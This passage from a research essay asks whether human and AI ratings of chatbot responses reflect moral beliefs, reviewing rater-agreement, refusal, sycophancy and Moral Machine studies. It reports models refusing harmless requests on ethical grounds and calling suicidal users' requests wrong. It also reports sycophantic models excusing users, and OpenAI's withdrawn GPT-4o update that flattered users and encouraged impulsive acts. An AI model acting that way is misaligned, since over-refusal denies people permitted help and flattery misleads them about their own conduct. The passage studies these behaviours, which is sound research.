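A value of 1 would mean that ratings differed only because the responses did. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The eight qualities scored between 0.087 and 0.295. Ratings diverged more on responses about suicide (an average deviation of 0.598 points) than on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.461 points).

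The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a chatbot acknowledges its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Interviews showed that she gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, because it could not know how isolated they were or what help they could get. Her colleague was satisfied if it did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both had read the same description of good boundaries, but they disagreed about what a chatbot should do for a vulnerable person.

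The figures probably overstate how much these psychiatrists would disagree when comparing responses. If one rates two responses 4 and 5 and another rates them 2 and 3, they are two points apart on each but would choose the same winner. The intraclass correlation counts this consistent difference in strictness as disagreement, although it wouldn't affect a comparison. Three people are also too few to show how common such differences are among psychiatrists.

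The results also show a limit of asking separate questions, since raters may answer all eight from one overall impression. Ratings for the severity of harm and its likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished the two, although the rubric listed them separately. For one psychiatrist, ratings for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901.

However, the disagreement is also some evidence that the ratings expressed moral beliefs. The psychiatrists could explain their standards and rated according to them, as we would expect if the ratings expressed considered views. Averaging the ratings would erase the information they give about each psychiatrist's standards.

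### Surveys, content moderation and AI judges

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare the work of raters to two older practices, survey research, which asks people what they think and tries to represent a defined population, and content moderation, which decides what a platform permits. They argue that RLHF combines the two and falls short of survey standards, including the basic one of measuring what it is supposed to measure. They object that developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, then filter out or merge the raters' disagreements. This objection fits OpenAI's 2022 procedure well but Anthropic's less well, because Anthropic left more to its raters and did not remove them for disagreeing.

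A company that wants its policy applied consistently has good reason to train raters until they agree. The resulting data can suit the company but not someone studying moral opinion, because training survey respondents this way would teach them what to answer.

Consistency is also a reason to use AI judges. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its initial models on human choices about helpfulness only. To make them less harmful, it had a language model judge responses by written principles. Coyne thinks such a judge partly extends the judgement of the people who write the principles, but also applies them using meanings and intuitions absorbed from human text. Coyne also discusses a variant in which a representative group of citizens chooses the principles, which gives the public some authority over them. But the group's views are about general rules, and a person who endorses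 a rule against deception might still excuse a particular false sick note.

AI judges can be given the same kind of vague instructions as human raters. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that tells a language model to use its "overall judgement", much as Anthropic had told its raters in 2022. The model must give a single yes or no answer on whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without modesty or care. Another prompt in the paper asks which of two answers readers of the discussion site Reddit would be more likely to upvote. This makes clear whose opinion counts, but it concerns popularity rather than what is right.

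Outsiders can do little to check which instructions shape current models. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public technical reports and product documentation from 2017 onwards and conclude that developers disclose too little about RLHF for anyone to meaningfully assess whose views their systems reflect. The 2022 papers remain unusually informative because they print parts of the instructions.

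## Ratings of refusals

When a chatbot declines a request on moral grounds, a rater can ask whether it should have helped, which is a clear moral question. She may also just dislike being turned away or lectured. Response A in the sick-note example withholds the note and sounds like a reprimand, so it could put her off in both ways. Refusals are therefore a good test of whether asking directly about ethics removes the effect of style. Researchers have large records of how people vote on refusals when nobody mentions ethics, and in one experiment they asked people directly whether a refusal was ethically appropriate.

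### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, type a request, read answers from two models, and pick the one they prefer or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest and was 88 per cent accurate in a test. The labels distinguished ethical refusals, in which the model cites harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, in which it cites something it cannot do, such as look up the current price of gold.

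| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of the time and technical refusals 13 per cent.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because they can seem patronising, but the users who received them had also asked for different things. Someone who asks for the price of gold can see why a model without internet access can't provide it, whereas someone who asks for a risky joke knows that the model could write one. About 70 per cent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds passed OpenAI's automatic check for harmful content, including some for light-hearted jokes and some about cheating in video games. A vote against such a refusal may express a sound moral judgement that the request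 was harmless, or only annoyance. The voters had also typed the requests themselves, so they had a stake in getting an answer.

Ethical refusals did somewhat better when the check flagged the request. They won 11 per cent of the time instead of 7, and lost 43 per cent instead of 55. Pasch takes this as a sign that users accept refusals that seem justified. If so, moral judgement has some influence on the votes. However, the other model is probably also more likely to refuse a plainly harmful request, and two refusals will often tie whatever the voter thinks of them. Ties did rise, from 38 to 45 per cent. Pasch acknowledges that the votes do not show why users preferred one response to another.

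Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *What's In My Human Feedback?* without deciding in advance what to look for. They used software to find recurring features in the responses and check which ones predicted people's choices. In the LMArena data, one of the seven datasets they studied, users tended to vote against refusals. Tastes also varied with the setting. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the raters in Anthropic's 2022 data disliked them.

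Users also tend to leave after a refusal. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared near-identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of 13 well-measured cases, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. But a user who leaves may have no moral objection to the refusal.

AI judges favour ethical refusals more often than users do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) had two language models judge the Arena comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the ethical refusal 31 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3 70B 27 per cent, against 8 per cent for users. Pasch attributes the gap to training that teaches models to value refusals. GPT-4o voted against ethical refusals about as often as users did (50 and 51 per cent), but it declared fewer ties (19 per cent against 41), and nearly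 all of the difference became wins for the refusal. It also declared fewer ties with technical refusals, but the difference was split about evenly between wins and losses. A developer who replaces users with GPT-4o would therefore reward ethical refusals in many cases where users expressed no preference.

### Asking whether a refusal is ethical

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked people directly about the ethics of refusals. They recruited 480 participants in the United States, who each used four simulated chatbots covering dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants rated responses one at a time rather than choosing between two, giving 3,840 ratings in total.

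Participants sent each chatbot two requests that looked innocuous, and for each request they read a motive to adopt. One motive was harmless and the other malicious. A participant who asked which documents verify someone's identity might play a notary preparing for a signing, or a person planning to impersonate somebody. The chatbot's response took no account of the motive, because GPT-4o had written five responses to each request in advance:

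- a full answer;
- partial compliance, which gives vague general information without saying that anything is missing;
- redirection, which declines but offers related information;
- an explained refusal, which declines and gives a reason;
- a bare refusal, such as "I can't answer that."

For one group of participants, the chatbots fully answered the requests with harmless motives and used the other four strategies on those with malicious motives. For the other group, they did the reverse. After each response, participants answered ten questions on 7-point scales. These covered helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other reactions, and how appropriate the response was "from an ethical standpoint". The ethical question included an instruction to consider how well the response balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, given the participant's motive. This question addressed ethics more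 directly than anything on Chatbot Arena, but it made helpfulness part of the ethical rating.

Zheng and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the ethical ratings. They reported the results as eta squared:

η² = variation in ratings associated with the factor / total variation in ratings

Eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, where variation means the sum of squared distances from the average. If every full answer scored 6 and every other response scored 3, response strategy would explain all the variation and its eta squared would be 1. If every strategy had the same average rating, it would be 0. (Some versions exclude from the total any variation explained by other factors, which makes little difference here.) Response strategy accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in ethical ratings (eta squared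 0.219), and the user's motive accounted for 0.04 per cent (eta squared 0.0004).

Participants may have considered the user's motive despite its tiny eta squared. That figure compares the average rating of responses to malicious users with the average for harmless users, and both averages mix answers with refusals. If participants gave a 6 for helping a harmless user or refusing a malicious one, and a 2 for the opposite, both averages would be 4 and the eta squared for motive would be zero, even though every rating depended on motive. Testing whether the response suited the motive is fairer. That factor had an eta squared of 0.013, and responses that did not suit the motive scored 0.38 points lower. Strategy still explained about 17 times as much of the variation in ratings.

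A second regression allowed the effect of each strategy to vary with the user's motive. Adding up its coefficients gives an expected ethical rating for every combination of strategy and motive. The table shows how far each rating falls below the one for a full answer to a user with a harmless motive.

| Response | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 |
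| Explained refusal | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Redirection | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Bare refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |

Participants rated a bare refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when the motive was malicious, and an explained refusal about 0.6 points more appropriate, so their ratings responded to a morally relevant fact. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on the regression's interaction terms, but those terms cannot be interpreted without the separate mismatch penalty, which applies to every refusal of a harmless user.

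Even when playing a user with a malicious motive, though, participants rated the full answer above every kind of refusal. Some may have believed on reflection that the chatbot was right to answer. It could not see the motive, and one of the requests was for the benefits of a balanced diet, information that a user might want for a misleading advertisement but could easily find elsewhere. Others may have stayed in character and resented not getting what their character wanted. Both explanations would produce the same ratings, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how consistently people kept to their roles.

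Response strategy includes whether the chatbot helped at all, as well as its manner. Comparing bare refusals with explained ones best isolates the effect of manner, since both withhold the answer. Explained refusals scored 0.91 points higher on ethical appropriateness and 0.77 points higher on satisfaction, so asking about ethics instead of satisfaction did not reduce the effect of manner. It did reduce the penalty for refusing, since a bare refusal scored 3.45 points below a full answer on satisfaction but only 2.36 points below on ethical appropriateness. Participants distinguished to some extent between what pleased them and what they thought ethical, but the way the chatbot refused affected both ratings.

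The high ratings for partial compliance need particular caution, because participants may not have noticed that the chatbot was being deliberately vague. When asked how far it had complied, they rated partial compliance only 1.34 points below a full answer, compared with 4.18 points below for a bare refusal. Zheng and colleagues describe the strategy as creating an illusion of compliance. Someone who learned that the vagueness was deliberate might consider it less honest than a plain no.

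### Refusals that raise no ethical question

People may prefer explained refusals for reasons unrelated to morality. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 responses each to factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and others false. In four of the five groups, either two or four of the 18 were refusals. Unexplained refusals said only that the AI could not answer, while explained ones added that it had found too little or conflicting information.

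Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and were not asked for a moral judgement. When refusals were rare, an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were more frequent, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

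These refusals didn't accuse the user of anything, yet people still disliked them and preferred an explanation when refusals were rare. The same preference could explain some of the 0.91-point advantage that Zheng and colleagues found on their ethical question. Participants who were less annoyed by an explained refusal may have rated it better on every scale, including the ethical one.

### When manner is a moral matter

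People can wrong each other by the way they say no. A rater's objection to manner can therefore be a moral judgement, although so far manner has counted as something that interferes with one. If a doctor rightly refuses a prescription but sneers at the patient for asking, the patient has a moral complaint about the sneer. A rater may likewise reject response A because she believes that a chatbot should not scold an adult who asks for help with a letter. She may find the scolding disrespectful, or paternalistic because it treats the user as someone who cannot be trusted to run his own life. Her belief can be as moral and as considered as the belief that lying is wrong.

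Such a rater would find much to object to in current models' refusals. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the reasons they gave for refusing. About 70 per cent of refusals appealed to ethics, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the company's rules and 1 per cent claimed inability. Li and colleagues draw on a theory of politeness in which a refusal threatens "face", the self-image a person claims in front of others. Claiming inability puts the blame for the refusal on the model, citing rules puts it on the company, and calling the request wrong puts it on the user.

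Models have also become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4 per cent. When requests concerned suicide or self-harm, around 40 per cent of refusals still described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. A rater who objected to one of these responses could have a serious moral reason, because shaming a suicidal person may do harm. Li and colleagues did not test how users react, so their results do not show how often raters object for this reason.

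Some raters have principled reasons for caring about tone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who explained a choice by citing openness and a tone that did not dismiss the user, though an observer who saw only the choice might have thought the rater wanted more detail. The advantage of explained refusals is also consistent with a moral view, since giving someone a reason treats them as entitled to one. Pasch's results cast some doubt on the idea that lecturing is the main complaint. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. If lecturing were the main complaint and made up most of the extra words, longer refusals should do worse, but the extra words may instead offer useful alternatives.

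The objection succeeds against any method that treats all effects of tone as noise, because part of the tone term in the weighted sum of differences may belong with the moral term. But this makes a choice harder to interpret. A rater who picks B because A is condescending may still believe that nobody should write the false note. Her choice would then express one of her moral beliefs and conflict with another. Her recorded choice would be the same if A had merely irritated her.

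To separate the two explanations, researchers would need one response that is annoying but respectful and another that is pleasant but condescending. Rewriting the scolding refusal politely would not be enough, because both an irritated rater and a principled one would prefer the polite version. Both new responses should refuse to write the false sick note, offer to draft an honest request for leave, and be the same length. Response D could be stiff, repetitive and full of stock phrases, but leave the decision about Friday to the user. Response E could be warm and funny, but tell the user that he isn't the best judge of whether he needs a day off and will thank the chatbot later. A rater moved only by irritation at clumsy prose would pick E. A rater who thinks paternalism is wrong, and cares about it enough, would pick D even though she enjoys reading it less.

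The researchers should first ask other people how annoying and how condescending they find each response, to confirm that the more annoying responses are less condescending. The raters should judge a conversation between the chatbot and someone else, so that the chatbot isn't refusing them.

A second comparison could keep D and E almost unchanged but make the user a twelve-year-old who wants a note for school. Many people object to paternalism towards adults but accept it towards children, so a rater who holds that view should be more likely to choose E this time. A rater who preferred D for its prose would have no similar reason to switch. Someone might still have picked D the first time because she disliked E's jokes, so the researchers would need several versions with different humour, and they should ask raters to explain their choices.

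## Approval of advice that excuses the user

Suppose the user who wanted Friday off sends the false sick note, and a colleague has to work a double shift. The colleague is furious, so the user asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong. One answer says he was entitled to a rest, and another says he owes an apology. He may prefer the first because he believes it, or just because he is glad to be excused. Giving both answers the same tone would not show which explanation is right, because any relief he feels comes from the moral verdict itself.

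Researchers call it "sycophancy" when an AI agrees with users excessively or flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models excuse people who ask for advice, then tested how such advice affected 2,405 participants.

### AI advice and the verdicts of bystanders

Cheng and colleagues compared the judgments of 11 models with those of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases. The forum never took the writer's side in this sample only because the researchers selected the posts that way, so strangers may excuse people more often than the comparison suggests.

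Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave more detail in an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title. They treated the top comment as the forum's verdict, although other readers may have disagreed with it. They also had the models give only a verdict, whereas a chatbot would normally explain its answer and might qualify it. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are no longer the latest.

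On 3,027 more general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. These figures count only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, about 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in a letter to the journal *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's argument that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, because people are probably sycophantic there too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen third parties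 with no personal stake because people often see AI as a neutral outsider, and verdicts from paid online workers had given similar results. They left open whether friends and relatives would be more lenient.

The forum's readers are more like Rawls's competent judges than the writer is, since they gain nothing from the verdict. But they have heard only the writer's side of the story, and the writer may know things about the relationship that they don't.

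Meng's point about roles also affects what a favourable rating means. A friend who says "you had every right" after a terrible week may be doing what a good friend should. Someone who rates the same words highly when a chatbot says them may value them as comfort without believing the user was in the right.

### Three experiments with affirming and disapproving advice

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the writer of one of four Reddit posts. The forum had found each writer in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read advice that either affirmed the writer's conduct or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the advice had a warm or a machine-like tone. The other used identical advice but told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had.

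In the third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues accepted only people who had experienced something very similar to one of four ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite.

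Participants then rated the advice and their own conduct, mostly on 7-point scales. The table shows the estimated effect of affirming advice compared with disapproving advice.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
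| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to make amends combined apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effect also appeared when participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirming advice.

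The effect on approval was modest. In the experiment with real conflicts, people whose behaviour the chatbot affirmed rated its advice about 9 per cent higher than people who were told their behaviour was unacceptable. This implies that the second group still thought fairly well of the advice, rating it about 5.1 out of 7 on average. The reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the affirmed group would have rated the advice higher than one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time.

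The differences in moral belief are harder to interpret because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. Affirming advice may have made people more confident that they were right, or disapproving advice may have made them less confident. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often took supposedly neutral answers as implicit approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the affirming chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This experiment measured different attitudes, so it does not contradict the results in the table, but it suggests that disapproving advice may account for part of the differences in moral belief.

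### Whether approval matched what participants believed

Each participant in the three experiments rated one kind of advice. None of them chose between an affirming and a disapproving answer about the same conflict, so the ratings do not measure how often people would pick the affirming answer when comparing the two.

The ratings also don't show that people approved of advice they thought was morally wrong. Those who received affirming advice were more convinced afterward that they had been right. In the first imagined experiment, the average belief in being right was about 3.3 out of 7 after disapproving advice and about 5.3 after affirming advice, on opposite sides of the midpoint. If the sick-note user now believes that he did nothing wrong, he has good reason to give a high rating to advice that told him so, and his approval matches his current moral belief. But participants gave their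 moral verdicts only after receiving the advice, so nobody can tell whether it persuaded them or they already thought so.

A person could sincerely hold such a belief without having thought it through. Affirming answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so people who received them had less reason to think about it. Participants with real conflicts also had something to gain from believing they were right, because someone who did nothing wrong owes no apology. If one conversation with a randomly assigned chatbot can shift a person's judgment of his own conduct by a point or more, that judgment is probably not stable.

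People may also have overestimated how much independent support their view had. Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the source, affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective. A user who does not realize that a chatbot is repeating his own opinion lacks information he needs to judge its advice.

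These objections apply equally to people who received disapproving advice. The chatbot in the third experiment had instructions to condemn the user's conduct whatever the facts were, and it had only the user's account. Some participants probably became more willing to apologise for something that was not their fault. More apologies therefore don't necessarily mean better moral judgement.

Other results show that approval can change without a detectable change in moral belief. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated the quality of advice 0.64 points higher, and their moral trust in the adviser 1.09 points higher, when they were told that a person had written it than when they thought an AI had written the same words. The supposed source had no significant effect on whether they thought they were right or on their willingness to make amends. *Warning labels shift perceptions of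 sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 2,800 people who discussed a personal dispute with an affirming chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and one version of the banner also stated the harm this can do. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

Tone affected ratings of refusals but mattered much less here. A warm, informal style had no significant effect on how participants rated the quality of the advice or on their moral verdicts. They seem to have approved of the affirming advice more for its content than its tone.

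A personal stake probably contributed to that approval, but the experiments do not measure its effect. Affirming advice raised quality ratings more in the imagined conflicts, where participants had nothing real to lose, than in the real ones. But the imagined conflicts also involved a single written reply, different disputes and a clear crowd verdict against the writer. To isolate the stake, researchers could show the same answers, with the same facts, to both parties in a dispute and to a bystander. If each party preferred the answer that took their own side and the bystander favored neither, the quality of the advice could hardly explain the difference.

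### When people choose between answers

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose the one they would most like to continue talking to. Participants chose the affirming chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot more often described its advice as the most objective.

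These explanations suggest that many people chose the affirming chatbot for its company without endorsing its judgement. They may not have thought they wanted company from an AI. In another of these experiments, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support, and they wanted much less emotional support from an AI than from someone close to them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence on a larger scale in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed 15,000 response comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses on about two dozen features, including truthfulness, politeness, humour, empathy, confidence and agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice, using a weighted sum like the one for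 the sick note. Each feature counted as 1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B had more and 0 if they were equal.

With everything else equal, a single feature raised a response's chance of being chosen from 50 per cent to at most about 56 per cent. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative manner sometimes predicted choices better. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. Together, the features correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in new comparisons, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

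This is weak evidence about moral belief, because moral rightness was not one of the features. Anthropic's raters had also written the messages, so a response that matched the user's beliefs often matched the rater's own. A rater who picks the response that agrees with her may be picking the one she thinks is true.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters who had no such connection to the user. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, then showed crowdworkers a helpful correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Raters with no personal stake can therefore still choose badly if they lack the relevant facts.

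Later researchers have found that raters' preference for agreement depends heavily on who is choosing and what the user has claimed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of comparisons: Anthropic's, votes on Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study differences in values. They used a language model to judge how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They measured the preference for agreement as the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

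Overall, this gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was that both responses were equally agreeable. The gaps for particular kinds of claim varied much more:

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
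| Contested, about a moral or interpersonal matter | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about a moral or interpersonal matter | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement, Anthropic's paid raters slightly favoured it, and people in Community Alignment leaned against it. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own requests, so a personal stake could explain the difference. Their preference for agreement grew with the importance of the claim, from 7.8 points when little depended on it to 16.3 when a lot did, whereas among Anthropic's raters it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. But the three groups also saw different conversations and had different instructions, and either could explain the pattern. The results also depend on the moral opinions of the language model that labelled the claims, since a voter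 might have thought that a claim it labelled invalid was correct.

People may also want sympathy without wanting an excuse. *ELEPHANT* (2025) analyzes 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other datasets. The preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used less direct language, but they were no more likely to accept how the user framed the problem. On this evidence, the sick-note user might prefer an answer that acknowledges how exhausted he was, whether or not it accepts his assumption that the lie harmed nobody.

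Disagreeing with users more can lower their approval of a chatbot even when flattering them more does not raise it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss contested policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. Another 198 received feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version that put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Two deliberately sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time in one test. Naveed and Fain contrast these results with Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI.

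### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues used a version from November 2024, so their results do not depend on this update.

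The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. It did not report how much each change had contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

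Users had also approved of the update before its release. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of them and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used it. The results were good, and the model also did well on most of the company's automated tests, though none of these specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

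The testers' doubts may not have been moral objections. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. They also judged the model partly by OpenAI's published principles for its behaviour, so in Coyne's terms they were extending the designers' judgement. But they had no personal interest in being told they were right, unlike a user seeking reassurance about a quarrel.

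A thumbs-up is even harder to interpret than a response comparison, since it doesn't show what the user would have thought of a different answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, in thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, users were more likely to approve of conversations flagged as potentially disempowering than of conversations in general. Those users may have agreed with what Claude told them, but they rated the conversations before they could know how acting on it would turn out.

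After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

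## The Moral Machine: forced choices and stated beliefs

The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors to judge accidents involving self-driving cars, met several conditions for a faithful measure of moral belief that ordinary comparisons of AI responses fail. Visitors had almost nothing to gain from their verdicts, unlike a person who asks a chatbot about his own quarrel. The accidents were invented, and every fact in them was certain. Tone played no part because visitors chose between two outcomes rather than two pieces of writing. But the site had no tie option, and critics argued that this one omission made people appear to hold beliefs that they reject.

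### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. In each accident, a car's brakes fail, and it must either stay on course or swerve. Staying on course kills one group of one to five characters and spares another, and swerving does the reverse. The user answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of two pictures.

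The accidents varied along nine dimensions:

- humans or pets;
- more lives or fewer;
- young or old;
- women or men;
- fit or less fit;
- higher or lower social status;
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally;
- pedestrians or passengers;
- staying on course or swerving.

Users saw 13 accidents per session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 focused on the first six dimensions in the list, with two accidents for each. In every accident, the software also randomized which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

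Users most strongly favoured sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status. The preference for the young conflicts with a rule that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which would forbid cars to distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not conclude that governments should follow the public on this, and they warned that their self-selected users might not represent any country's population.

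### How conjoint analysis separates the dimensions

Awad and colleagues calculated these effects by conjoint analysis, which relies on the dimensions varying independently. Suppose every accident sets a child against an elderly person, and exactly one of the two is crossing legally. Users decide as follows:

| Who crosses legally | Child spared | Elderly person spared |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 80% | 20% |
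| Elderly person | 60% | 40% |

If both accidents come up equally often, users spare the child 70 per cent of the time and the elderly person 30 per cent, so being young raises the chance of being spared by 40 percentage points. They spare whoever is crossing legally 60 per cent of the time, the average of 80 and 40, so crossing legally raises the chance by 20 points. The two estimates don't distort each other because the child obeys the law in half of the accidents.

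Now suppose the child crosses legally in 90 per cent of the accidents, and users decide as before. They spare the child 78 per cent of the time and the lawful person 76 per cent. Being young now seems to be worth 56 points and crossing legally 52, so the two look almost equally important. An analyst who had recorded both dimensions could still compare the rows of the table separately, but would have few accidents in which the child crossed illegally. If the child always crossed legally, no analysis could separate age from lawfulness.

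Awad and colleagues avoided this problem because their software composed the accidents. The differences between naturally written AI responses are rarely so controlled. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, people perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. These associations were weak, but for five of the seven qualities in the survey, people's perceptions were most closely associated with a feature that the survey had not mentioned, such as length. The weights also changed with the subject. The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, so an estimate from one mix of conversations may not hold for another.

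Some combinations cannot exist. For example, a refusal to write the false sick note cannot be as useful to the user as the note.

### Three studies with another option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine asked whom a car should kill without letting anyone answer that the car should ignore who people are. In their first study, they randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey, both of which asked about one dimension at a time. The first version offered only two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The second added the option of treating the lives of both groups equally.

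People who had to choose gave much the same answers as Moral Machine users, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

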